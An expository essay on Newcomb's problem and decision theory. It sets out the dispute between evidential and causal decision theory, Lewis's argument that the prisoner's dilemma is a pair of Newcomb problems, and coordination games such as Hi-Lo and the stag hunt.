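# Newcomb's problem and coordination among agents who cannot bind one another

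## Newcomb's problem, its two analyses and the meaning of binding

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how someone ought to choose given her beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the problem, the rule of taking the option that leaves you better off whatever the situation conflicts with the rule of taking the option associated with the best results. A similar conflict arises in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what several people do. If two people think alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's, even though neither choice affects the other. Whether such evidence can be a reason to act matters most when people cannot bind one another to a joint plan, since they may have no other reason to follow it.

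In Nozick's story, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices puts two boxes before you. One holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. If the being expected you to take the closed box alone, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, or to decide by tossing a coin, it left the closed box empty. You know all of this, and the being has made its prediction and left before you choose.

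Nozick restated the case for each answer in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column that consists mostly of Nozick's own text. The case for taking only the closed box is that the being almost certainly foresaw your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000,000 if you take that box alone and $1,000 if you take both. The case for taking both is that the $1,000,000 is already either in the closed box or not. If it is there, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the closed one. If it is not, you get $1,000 and nothing, respectively. Taking both boxes therefore gets you $1,000 more in either case.

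### The two formulas

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, uses a version with smaller sums. The boxes are now L (for "less") and M (for "more"), and you may take exactly one of them. A predictor has filled them according to its forecast of your choice:

| | Predictor expected L | Predictor expected M |
|---|---|---|
| You take L | $100 | $0 |
| You take M | $110 | $10 |

The predictor is 90% reliable, which means that, given that you take a box, there is a 90% chance it predicted you would take that box. Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* repeats the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning that a predictor may be right in nine out of ten forecasts and still be much less reliable in this sense. Suppose it predicts L for 10 people in 100 and M for the other 90. It is right about nine of the first group, who take L, and wrong about nine of the second, who also take L.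 Eighteen people have then taken L, but it predicted L for only nine of them, so only half find $100.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should judge an act by how good you can expect things to be, given that you do it. Write K for a state of the world, here one of the two forecasts, and pay(X, K) for what option X brings in that state. The evidential value of X is

V(X) = Σ P(K | X) × pay(X, K)

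where the sum runs over the possible states and P(K | X) is the probability of K given that you choose X. For the two boxes this comes to

V(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

V(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

So the evidential theorist takes L, which has a much higher expected value. With these sums, its expected value stays higher as long as the predictor is more than 55% reliable. In the million-dollar version the threshold is only 50.05%, as many of Gardner's readers worked out.

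Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should judge an act by what you can expect it to bring about. The forecast lies in the past and your choice does nothing to it, so the causal theorist weighs each state by its plain probability, without conditioning on the choice:

U(X) = Σ P(K) × pay(X, K)

Let p be your probability, before choosing, that the predictor expected L. Then

U(L) = 100p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p

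U(M) = 110p + 10 × (1 − p) = 100p + 10

M is worth $10 more than L for every value of p. If you feel sure that you will take L, then p is 0.9, so L is worth $90 and M $100. If you feel sure that you will take M, L is worth $10 and M $20. Making the predictor infallible does not narrow the gap. Some philosophers think that one-boxing is plainly right in that case, since you are just choosing between two known sums. Howard Sobel defended, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* endorses, the causal reply that a one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have done better by taking both boxes.

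The formulas differ only in having P(K | X) where the other has P(K). MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the difference in terms borrowed from statistics. An evidential theorist conditions on the act: she looks at the cases in which people like her do it, and asks how those cases turn out. A causal theorist intervenes: she imagines somebody reaching in from outside and setting the act, which cuts its ties to whatever normally produces it, including the habits of mind that the predictor studied. (They treat a third view alongside these two, functional decision theory, on which you choose how every instance of your decision procedure should behave.)

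The causal view can also be stated in everyday grammar. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability that the state *would* obtain if you *were* to perform the act. Since your choice does not cause the forecast, "if I were to take M, the predictor would have expected L" is exactly as probable as "the predictor expected L". But the conditional probability that the predictor expected L, given that you take M, is only 10%.

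### When dominance is a safe guide

An option dominates another if it does better whatever other agents and the rest of the world do. M dominates L in the table above, but this may not settle the choice, because dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory opens with the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study.

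If passing is worth 100 and the effort of studying subtracts 10, idleness is better by 10 in both columns, just as M is. But if studying raises the student's chance of passing from 20% to 80%, studying is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 70, and idleness is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. The student's mistake was to treat the result as fixed when his own choice affects it.

A further difficulty is that dominance depends on how one draws the table. Schmidtz and Wright redraw Newcomb's problem with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". With Gallow's payoffs, taking L then brings $100 or $0, and taking M brings $10 or $110, so neither option dominates. If the predictor has a 90% chance of being correct, the expected values are again $90 for L and $20 for M. Since the problem and its payoffs are the same in both tables, the reason for choosing one set of columns over the other has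 to come from outside the table.

Nozick's first idea was that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. That rule rules out the student's error, but it also leads to taking one box. He gave it up because of a case about a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any son of S is certain to have it. Whoever inherits the gene also inherits a leaning toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life to professional baseball, with or without the disease. Choosing baseball would be a sign that T is his father, but Nozick, writing in Gardner's column, calls it "perfectly wild" to choose it for that reason. The choice changes the man's estimate of who his father is, but not who his father is. On this view, dominance requires states that the act cannot *influence*,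 though they may be statistically linked to it. The two forecasts meet this requirement, but "the predictor is correct" does not, because once the forecast has been made, your choice helps to determine whether that statement is true.

The man in this example, however, can notice that he would prefer to be an academic before he decides anything, and that preference is already bad news about his father. Once he has taken it into account, the decision itself may tell him very little more, in which case the evidential theorist can also recommend graduate school. Nozick also cautioned that nobody can settle a hard case just by producing an easy one with the same structure, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to answer them differently.

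Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, but would take only the closed box if they could not rule out some influence. A person who takes one box may therefore be a causal theorist who doubts the set-up rather than an evidential theorist.

### The best case for each side, and how philosophers divide

The evidential argument doesn't require a theory of causation. You are about to choose and will get no more information. You believe that taking L goes with $100 nine times in ten, and that taking M goes with $10 nine times in ten. If you were to learn your choice from a newspaper, you would hope it was L. It seems odd that the rational choice could be one you would be sorry to learn you had made. Gallow, a causal theorist, accepts the oddity and concludes that you should sometimes be sad to learn that you are choosing rationally. A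 cruder and more famous version of the evidential argument is that one-boxers end up rich.

He argues for M with a case in which an evidential theorist plays on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, and cares only about how much Oliver gets. Oliver may look into the boxes but may not report what he sees. He looks and begs her to take M, as he would whatever he saw. She takes L. The producers then offer to let him tell her what is inside. She refuses, because after hearing it she would take M, and at present she values M at $20 and L at $90. They threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless she listens. She still refuses, because L minus the $60 is worth $30 to her, which is more than the $20 she assigns to M. She therefore pays $60 of Oliver's money to avoid accurate information about what is good for him.

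The evidential theorist can answer that people who listen go on to take M, and the orphans of people who take M mostly go home with $10, so refusing is the better bet for Oliver. But this only repeats the calculation that gave 90 and 20, and a causal theorist will again object that nothing she does now can alter what Oliver has already seen. Neither side has a premise that the other must accept. Not all two-boxers rely on dominance, however. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

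Nozick wrote in 1969 that the people he asked split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). The latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, also found professional philosophers divided. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.03% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% one box and 30.81% some other answer. Another 714 people, 40% of everyone who took the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. By contrast, of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two.

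### The prisoner's dilemma

The police hold two accomplices in separate rooms and invite each to testify against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual names for the two moves are "cooperate" (here, keep silent) and "defect" (testify). With Gallow's dollar amounts in place of prison terms, and your own payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

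| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $100, $100 | $0, $110 |
| You defect | $110, $0 | $10, $10 |

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma can be any numbers that keep the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels them, from best to worst, temptation ($110), reward ($100), punishment ($10) and sucker ($0). Defecting dominates because it pays you $10 more whatever the other player does. Your payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's move in place of the prediction, and Lewis claimed that the two problems are in fact one.

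A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own choice. If both players cooperate in this game, either gains $10 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, he also gains $10 by switching. If both defect, either loses $10 by switching, so mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, though it leaves each player $90 worse off than mutual cooperation would. The definition holds the other player's choice fixed and leaves out what one player's choice indicates about the other's.

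### Binding

An agreement is the obvious remedy, but only some agreements help. To bind is to fix a later choice irrevocably, whether your own or someone else's. Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when it is "without the possibility of binding agreements among participants" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

You bind yourself if, for example, you have an agent make your move, with orders to cooperate and no power to accept new ones. In the prisoner's dilemma this is worthless on its own, and it hurts you if the other player learns of it, because he then defects, collects $110 and leaves you with nothing.

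In Newcomb's problem, you can gain by binding yourself before the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose you can lock in L by then, and the forecast is 90% reliable for people who have done so. You can then expect $90. If you stay free and follow CDT, you will take M and can expect $20. Locking in L influences the forecast, so even a causal theorist would pay up to $70 for the lock beforehand, but nothing once the forecast has been made. The Stanford entry on causal decision theory similarly concedes that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although the act itself is irrational.

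Some of Gardner's correspondents hoped to outwit the predictor by firmly deciding on one box while it was watching, then changing their minds at the last minute and taking both. Such a decision is not binding, because the person can still reverse it. Nozick commented that these correspondents underestimated the predictor.

Binding another person usually takes a contract. Suppose both players sign one under which anyone who defects pays a $20 fine, and a court reliably collects it:

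| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $100, $100 | $0, $90 |
| You defect | $90, $0 | −$10, −$10 |

Cooperating now pays $10 more than defecting in each column, so it dominates, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. Any fine above $10 would do. Players can still defect, but if they care only about these payoffs, the fine has the same effect as removing the option. It is also easy to explain why players would sign, if the contract takes effect only when both have signed. Your signature gets you $100 instead of $10 if the other player signs, and you lose nothing if he refuses.

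A threat such as "defect, and I will see to it that you lose $20" can deter defection as the fine does, but unlike the court, the threatener may have no reason to follow through. Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, and in a one-shot game, which has no later round in which to reward or punish, the threatener gains nothing by it once the other player has defected. An opponent who can see this will ignore the threat unless the threatener has first bound himself to carry it out.

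The remaining case is a bare announcement, in which you tell the other player that you will cooperate and he tells you the same. This changes none of the numbers in the first table. Defecting still brings you $10 more whether or not he keeps his word, and the same is true for him. Many people do keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. If breaking your word would bother you by more than $10 worth, your discomfort has the same effect as the fine, and the first table misdescribed what you wanted. But if the table records everything the players care about, a promise can matter only as evidence of what its maker will do, and someone who means to defect has every reason to make the same promise.

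## Two prisoners who reason alike

If two prisoners cannot bind each other, each has to rely on evidence about what the other will do. A prisoner's own choice may be part of that evidence, since people in the same position often decide alike. By the late 1970s several philosophers had remarked that this makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

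### From the predictor to the partner

Lewis first swaps the prison terms for Newcomb's sums. You and your partner sit in separate rooms, and each of you may take $1,000 or decline it. Declining earns you nothing, but it gives your partner $1,000,000. With your own payoff first in each cell, the table is:

| | Partner declines | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| You decline | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
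| You take | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

Declining is the cooperative move. Taking the money brings you $1,000 more whatever your partner does, yet you each get only $1,000 if you both take it. (Lewis calls taking it "ratting", because he considers it rational.)

Your situation comes down to three facts. You may take a thousand dollars or leave it. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it. And you will get it if and only if your partner declines his thousand. The first two facts hold in Newcomb's problem as well, so Lewis only has to connect the third with the predictor. He does so by rewording the condition under which the million arrives:

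1. *I get my million if and only if the predictor expects me to decline.* This is Newcomb's problem as people usually tell it. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it.
2. *I get my million if and only if a process that could serve to predict my choice points to my declining.* Nobody has to form a belief about me. A computer could run the process and send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, and I would face the same decision.
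3. *I get my million if and only if my replica declines.* One way to predict what I will do is to put a replica of me in a replica of my situation and watch. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus.
4. *I get my million if and only if you decline.* The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same predicament, such as my fellow prisoner.

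The argument first widens Newcomb's condition to cover any process that carries information about the choice, then narrows it to one such process, the partner's decision. Someone who thinks Newcomb's problem needs an actual predictor, or a very good one, can reject the first step.

### How alike the two must be

A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica. Lewis replies that a poor replica is enough, and he works out how poor it can be. Let A be the probability that your partner takes the money given that you take it, and B the probability that he declines given that you decline. The evidential values are

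V(decline) = B × 1,000,000

V(take) = 1,000 + (1 − A) × 1,000,000

Write r for the ratio of the thousand to the million, which is 0.001. Dividing both values by a million shows that declining is better when B > r + 1 − A, or equivalently when

(A + B) / 2 > (1 + r) / 2

Lewis calls the left-hand side the average estimated reliability. The right-hand side is 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. If you think your partner will match you 501 times in 1,000 whatever you choose, an evidential theorist values declining at $501,000 and taking at $500,000. A causal theorist takes the thousand at any level of reliability, so the two theories disagree once reliability passes the threshold, which is only slightly better than chance. If a million dollars is worth less than a thousand times as much to you as a thousand dollars, r is larger and the threshold rises slightly, to 0.505 when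 r is 0.01.

The same condition is easier to use in terms of dependence, d, which is the probability that the other prisoner declines given that you decline, minus the probability that he declines given that you do not. Here d is B − (1 − A), so EDT recommends declining when d > r. Your confidence that your partner is generous does not matter. If you are 95% sure that he will decline whatever you do, then B is 0.95 and A is 0.05. The average reliability is one half, d is zero, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking the money.

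For other sums, let b be the benefit you receive when the other player cooperates and c what it costs you to cooperate. Cooperating makes the benefit more likely by d, so EDT recommends it when

d × b > c

With Gallow's payoffs, b is $100 and c is $10, so d must exceed 0.1. This is equivalent to the 55% threshold in Newcomb's problem, since a partner who matches your choice 55% of the time gives a d of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

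The rule assumes that b and c stay the same whatever the players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes Lewis's table with m for the million and t for the thousand, and says that any ordinary two-player dilemma fits this form. This is true of the order of the payoffs, but not always of their sizes. Suppose you get 5 if you alone defect, 3 if you both cooperate, 1 if you both defect and 0 if you alone cooperate. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 when you do and 0.4 when you do not, the expected payoff is 2.4 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.5 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. In both cases d is 0.4, but EDT recommends defecting in the first and cooperating in the second. Applying EDT to games like this one therefore requires both probabilities, not just the difference between them.

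### Playing against an exact copy

If your partner is certain to match you, d is 1, and an evidential theorist values declining at $1,000,000 and taking at $1,000. Nozick had already described such a dilemma between twins. (Real twins do cooperate with each other more than strangers do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but apparently not because of this reasoning.) Lewis would take the thousand even here, because a prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". Twins who both reason this way leave with $1,000 each, but on Lewis's view each would have left with nothing if he had declined. He thinks anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has to agree, since the reason is the same.

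Many people who accept two-boxing find this hard to believe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a stricter case in which the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is identical. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A causal theorist gives the other program some fixed probability p of cooperating, and finds that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. But the programs cannot do different things. Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT takes account of causal links but not logical ones. It varies one program's output while holding the other's fixed, although the same computation produces both.

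This makes CDT's figures look odd. Suppose the payoffs are Lewis's and you are 99% sure that your copy will take the money. CDT values declining at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. Yet you know that you will have $1,000,000 if you decline and $1,000 if you take, so once you have acted, you would not expect to receive either of CDT's figures. The causal theorist answers that the figures compare the two acts while holding fixed whatever your copy is in fact going to do, and are not forecasts of what you will receive.

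The causal theorist treats the copy's choice as a fixed background fact. Being already settled isn't enough to make it one, because the state in which both programs started settled your choice too, and you still regard that as up to you. The causal theorist has to argue instead that your thinking causes your move but not your copy's. The dispute is therefore again about whether only the effects of a choice should count in its favour, and the example of an exact copy makes that question vivid without resolving it.

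Practice rounds make the evidential argument even more vivid. Leslie (1991) imagines facing Newcomb's boxes twenty thousand times, choosing at the last moment and often as randomly as possible, and finding that the predictor had foreseen every choice. Someone who had practised like this against a copy would probably feel that the only real options were a million each and a thousand each. The causal reply is the same as for an infallible predictor, and Leslie allows that the grounds for opening both boxes could seem as strong as ever.

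The appeal to logical links also has a difficulty. Suppose the program is in fact going to defect. "If it had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated" and "if it had cooperated, its copy would still have defected" then both start from something the program's code rules out, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Preferring the first statement requires an account of what would happen if a deterministic program did something it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no satisfactory account exists. Their argument shows that two cells of CDT's table are impossible, but it does not supply a theory to replace the table.

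They do not think that the copy has to be perfect. If the other player does the same as you 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. With their payoffs b is 2 and c is 1, so d must exceed 0.5, which means a match at least three times in four. That is a much stricter demand than Lewis's 0.5005, and it depends entirely on the stakes. (Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" extends the argument from copies to strangers who reason equally well, while programs that read each other's code and cooperate only with a copy can rely on more than mere likeness.)

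Timing matters here, as it did for binding in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that if you could reprogram one of the two players after the copying, you should make it defect. But if you are writing a program that someone will copy and set to play against itself, you should not write one that follows CDT. A causal theorist can accept both pieces of advice, since what you write before the copying influences both players. The disagreement is only about what a player should choose once the copying has happened.

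### Objections to the identity

Sobel accepts part of Lewis's claim. He argues that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems but others are not, even when each player is nearly certain that both will do the same, because it matters why he is certain. Suppose you are 99% sure that you will take the thousand and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that your partner will take his. The probability that you match is then just over 98%, but the chance that he declines is 1% whatever you do, so d is zero. On either theory, declining has an expected value of $10,000 and taking has an expected value of $11,000, so both theories recommend taking the thousand.

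Lewis had allowed for such cases in a footnote. If the prisoners are too unlike, if both tend to choose at random, or if the thousand is too large a fraction of the million, they should take the thousand on every theory. He thought one could still call this "non-problem" a version of Newcomb's problem, because it satisfies the same three conditions. So he and Sobel differ mainly over whether the name requires a conflict between the theories. Philosophers have not settled on a usage. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, finds contributors using the name for different problems, only some of which require the two theories to disagree.

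José Luis Bermúdez objects that a prisoner's dilemma cannot also be a Newcomb problem. For your partner to stand in for the predictor, he argues, you must be confident that the two of you are alike. But then you cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which you act differently, and in a prisoner's dilemma all four outcomes must be possibilities you take seriously.

The argument's weak point is its demand for confidence. At a reliability of 50.1%, the prisoners act differently almost half the time, so all four outcomes are possible, and EDT and CDT still disagree. Even when the prisoners are very alike, it is not clear that they are no longer playing a game. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that on the usual analysis rational players can reach only one of the four outcomes, mutual defection, and nobody infers that they are not playing a game. One could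 add that a very reliable predictor makes two of the outcomes in Newcomb's problem just as unlikely. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, likewise judged Bermúdez's argument unsound and Lewis's position correct.

Bermúdez later put the difference another way. In Newcomb's problem one person chooses against a fixed background, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player faces someone else who is also deciding what to do and has his own stake in the result. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, similarly observes that the predictor has no self-interested ranking of the outcomes. As far as anyone can tell, it just wants the chooser to get something but not everything. A defender of Lewis can reply that the predictor wants to be right, which gives it a ranking of sorts. Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, describes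 versions in which the predictor, like the chooser, prefers correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing, though he adds that not every version is like this.

Lewis does not need the predictor to have preferences, because he compares the decisions of one player at a time. Your partner's stake in the game affects your decision only as evidence about his move. Regarding him as an independent reasoner does not break the parallel either. Two students who do the same sum in separate rooms reason independently, in that neither influences the other, but each one's answer is still good evidence of the other's. The conflict would disappear if your choices were independent in a different sense, so that yours gave you no evidence about his.

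Strategic reasoning can produce that kind too. Suppose you have worked out that rational players defect, and you are sure that your partner is rational. If you then found yourself cooperating, you would probably conclude that you had slipped, but you would have no reason to think he had too. In that case d is close to zero, and under EDT you should defect. But Lewis notes that partners can also be alike because they share the same sorts of irrationality. If you and your partner do, your slip is evidence that he slipped too.

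Woodward also objects to Lewis's closing remark that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". The common ones, such as trade disputes, price wars and overgrazed pastures, are repeated, often with the same partner, and in repeated play it can pay to cooperate because what a player does today can influence what his partner does tomorrow. This is a fair criticism of the remark, but that influence is an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, and it is absent from the one-shot game that Lewis's argument is about. Woodward further claims that someone who meets Newcomb's predictor again and again does better by always leaving the thousand. That is true of the average takings, but a causal theorist will still take the thousand every time unless leaving it affects a later prediction. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) accepts Lewis's link between the two problems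 and uses it in the other direction, arguing for both boxes in a single round and for one box when the rounds continue indefinitely.

### What you already know about yourself

Even if the problems are the same, EDT and CDT may disagree less often than Lewis's low threshold suggests. Your choice is evidence of what your partner will do because you have something in common. If you learn what that is before you choose, your choice may give you no further evidence about what your partner will do.

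Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with a tickle in the left little finger that you feel exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have checked your finger, your choice tells you nothing more about what is in the box. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that reflective people always have evidence almost as good as this tickle. Whatever leads a rational person to choose as the predictor foresaw must work by giving her certain beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, she already has the evidence that her choice would have provided. Eells made it a condition that she "monitors" her own deliberation, in a passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. This is the tickle defence of EDT, and it easily applies to Nozick's would-be scholar, who could notice which career he preferred before he picked one.

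Suppose two prisoners grew up in the same gang, which made both of them loyal or both of them wary, with equal probability. Loyal people decline the thousand 90% of the time and wary people 10% of the time, and once you know which kind they are, their choices are independent. Before a prisoner knows which kind he is, the probability that his partner declines is 82% if he declines and 18% if he takes the thousand. So d is 0.64, and EDT recommends declining. If he then learns that he is wary, the chance that his partner declines is 10% whatever he does, so declining is worth $100,000 and taking is worth $101,000. If he learns that he is loyal, the values are $900,000 and $901,000. In either case d drops to zero, and EDT recommends taking the thousand, as CDT does.

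The defence works here because the prisoner can observe a trait that reflects everything he and his partner have in common, and because nothing else that sways him also sways his partner. Bermúdez thinks that realistic cases are generally like this. In a later essay, which Gallow links to Eells's defence, he argues that people can collect the available evidence about a prediction before they act, so they learn nothing new about it from acting. According to Reuben Stern's essay in the same collection, EDT recommends keeping your money if you think you can choose in ways that nobody could have predicted, and paying if you think any choice you make is predictable. Gallow comments that predictability matters only to evidential theorists.

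With stakes like Lewis's, however, a prisoner's self-knowledge has to be almost complete before taking becomes the better choice. If it removed nearly all of the dependence but left a d of 0.01, declining would still be worth $9,000 more than taking. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, self-knowledge would only have to bring d below 0.5. How well a prisoner needs to know himself therefore depends on how much each player can give the other and how little it costs to give it.

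Exact copies are harder for the defence to handle. You may know all your beliefs and desires, and that your copy shares them, but still be deliberating. Whatever you then decide, your copy will decide too, so your choice remains perfect evidence of his. It stops giving you evidence only when you are already certain what you will do. But then EDT has trouble evaluating the alternative, because the probability of a state given an act that is certain not to happen is undefined.

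Brian Skyrms found a related difficulty in the defence's account of deliberation. Suppose you face Newcomb's boxes and think in small steps, growing more confident at each step that you will choose whichever option now has the higher evidential value. Suppose too that the surer you are of your choice, the less you learn from making it. While you are undecided, d is large, so one box looks better and you move towards it. As you near certainty d shrinks, and once it falls below r, two boxes look better and you move back. You settle where d equals r, almost but not completely sure of taking one box. If x is the probability of taking both boxes, and d is proportional to x(1 − x) and equals 0.8 when you are evenly divided, you stop when x is about 0.0003. Only someone who starts out nearly sure of taking both boxes will become certain of taking both. So knowing your own mind better does not always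 make EDT give the same answer as CDT.

Huttegger asks why a sensible person would stop at the resting point, since the choice and the contents of the box are still correlated there and there is more to find out. In his model, you keep learning about yourself even when the two options look equally good, and this goes on closing the gap between the two conditional probabilities. You may lean towards one box at first, but you end up certain of taking both. The result assumes that the gap always closes, which is much of what Eells's critics doubt. Huttegger himself thinks the theories still conflict for someone who does not expect to be fully effective as an agent. A prisoner who suspects that a last-minute impulse may decide for her is presumably in that position.

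Soares and Fallenstein offer a case in which, they argue, Eells's defence does not apply. An automated stock trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming, and can also predict perfectly whether the trader would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or if there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. An evidential trader pays, because paying means that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A causal trader refuses, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Traders who would pay lose $100.2 million on average, since they get the letter whenever there is no scandal, while traders who would refuse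 lose $0.6 million. The researcher's rule for sending letters links the scandal to the trader's choice, without any common cause that the trader could discover in its own motives. After getting the letter, a trader that is unsure whether it will pay is equally unsure whether there is a scandal.

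## Two partners who want the same result but cannot confer

A prisoner can gain at his partner's expense, which may seem to be the whole source of his trouble. But even partners who want exactly the same thing can miss the best result. In a game called Hi-Lo, you and a partner in another room each choose High or Low:

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | $10, $10 | $0, $0 |
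| You choose Low | $0, $0 | $1, $1 |

This is a common-interest game, meaning that all players rank the outcomes the same way. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone who plays it in experiments chooses High. It is difficult to explain why that is the rational choice.

Dominance doesn't settle the choice between High and Low, because the better option is whichever one your partner chooses. Nash equilibrium doesn't settle it either, because both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria. If you both choose Low, you lose $1 by switching alone.

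Let q be the probability that a causal theorist's partner chooses High. She values High at 10q and Low at 1 − q, so she chooses High if q is above 1/11. This threshold is low, but nothing in the game guarantees that q will exceed it. Her partner has reason to choose High only if he expects her to, so she has reason to expect High from him only if she thinks he expects it from her. Two causal theorists who were each sure that the other would choose Low would both choose Low. Both would have predicted correctly and followed CDT.

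An evidential theorist values High at 10 times the probability of a match given that she chooses High, and Low at 1 times the probability of a match given that she chooses Low. If a match is equally likely either way, then any positive chance of one makes High worth ten times as much as Low. But if her own choice tells her nothing about her partner's, she needs q to be above 1/11, as a causal theorist does, and if she is convinced that he will choose Low whatever she does, she should choose Low too. (The rule that d × b must exceed c does not apply here, since what High costs you depends on your partner's move.)

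So EDT gives two people who think alike a reason for High that CDT does not. A causal theorist will deny that the correlation is a reason to act. But he can't add, as he could in the prisoner's dilemma, that acting on it leaves you worse off whatever your partner does.

### The stag hunt

In Hi-Lo a failed attempt at the best result costs at most $1. The stag hunt, which takes its name from an example of Rousseau's, makes failure expensive. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman use Robert Aumann's payoffs:

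| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| You hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The hunters agree about which outcome is best but not about how to rank the others. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If your partner hunts stag with probability q, stag is worth 9q to you and hare is worth 7 + q, so CDT recommends stag only when q is above 7/8. At even odds, stag is worth 4.5 and hare 7.5. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium like the hare one "risk dominant", which in a symmetric game with two players and two moves means that its move is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either move.

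EDT favors hunting stag only slightly more. If your partner matches your choice with probability m whichever you choose, the expected payoff is 9m for stag and 8 − m for hare, so stag is better only when m exceeds 0.8. Under EDT, exact copies should hunt stag, but an agent whose partner matches her three times in four should hunt hare.

Talking beforehand would solve Hi-Lo. A partner who means to choose Low wants you to choose Low too, so he has no reason to announce High, and you can believe him if he does. Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is worthless in the stag hunt. A hunter who means to go after a hare gets 8 if you hunt stag and 7 if you don't, so he would promise to hunt stag even though he didn't intend to.

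So his promise does not prove that he intends to keep it. But a hunter who expects you to believe him does best by keeping his word, because a stag is worth 9 to him and deserting you is worth 8. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner does better by defecting whether or not he is believed. A promise to hunt stag is therefore less reliable than a binding agreement but more reliable than a prisoner's promise to keep silent.

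### Why High is the right choice

Harsanyi and Selten proposed a *payoff-dominance principle*, under which rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for every player, if one exists. It gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but as an extra axiom it only restates what needed explaining. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi gave it up after Aumann's argument about the stag hunt.

Thomas Schelling answered that people coordinate on *focal points*, options that stand out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, the most common answer was Grand Central Station. In Hi-Lo the $10 outcome stands out. Gold and Colman object that this may explain what people do without giving them a reason to do it. A combination of moves that stands out gives you a reason to play your part only if you expect your partner to play his, and he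 likewise needs to expect you to play yours.

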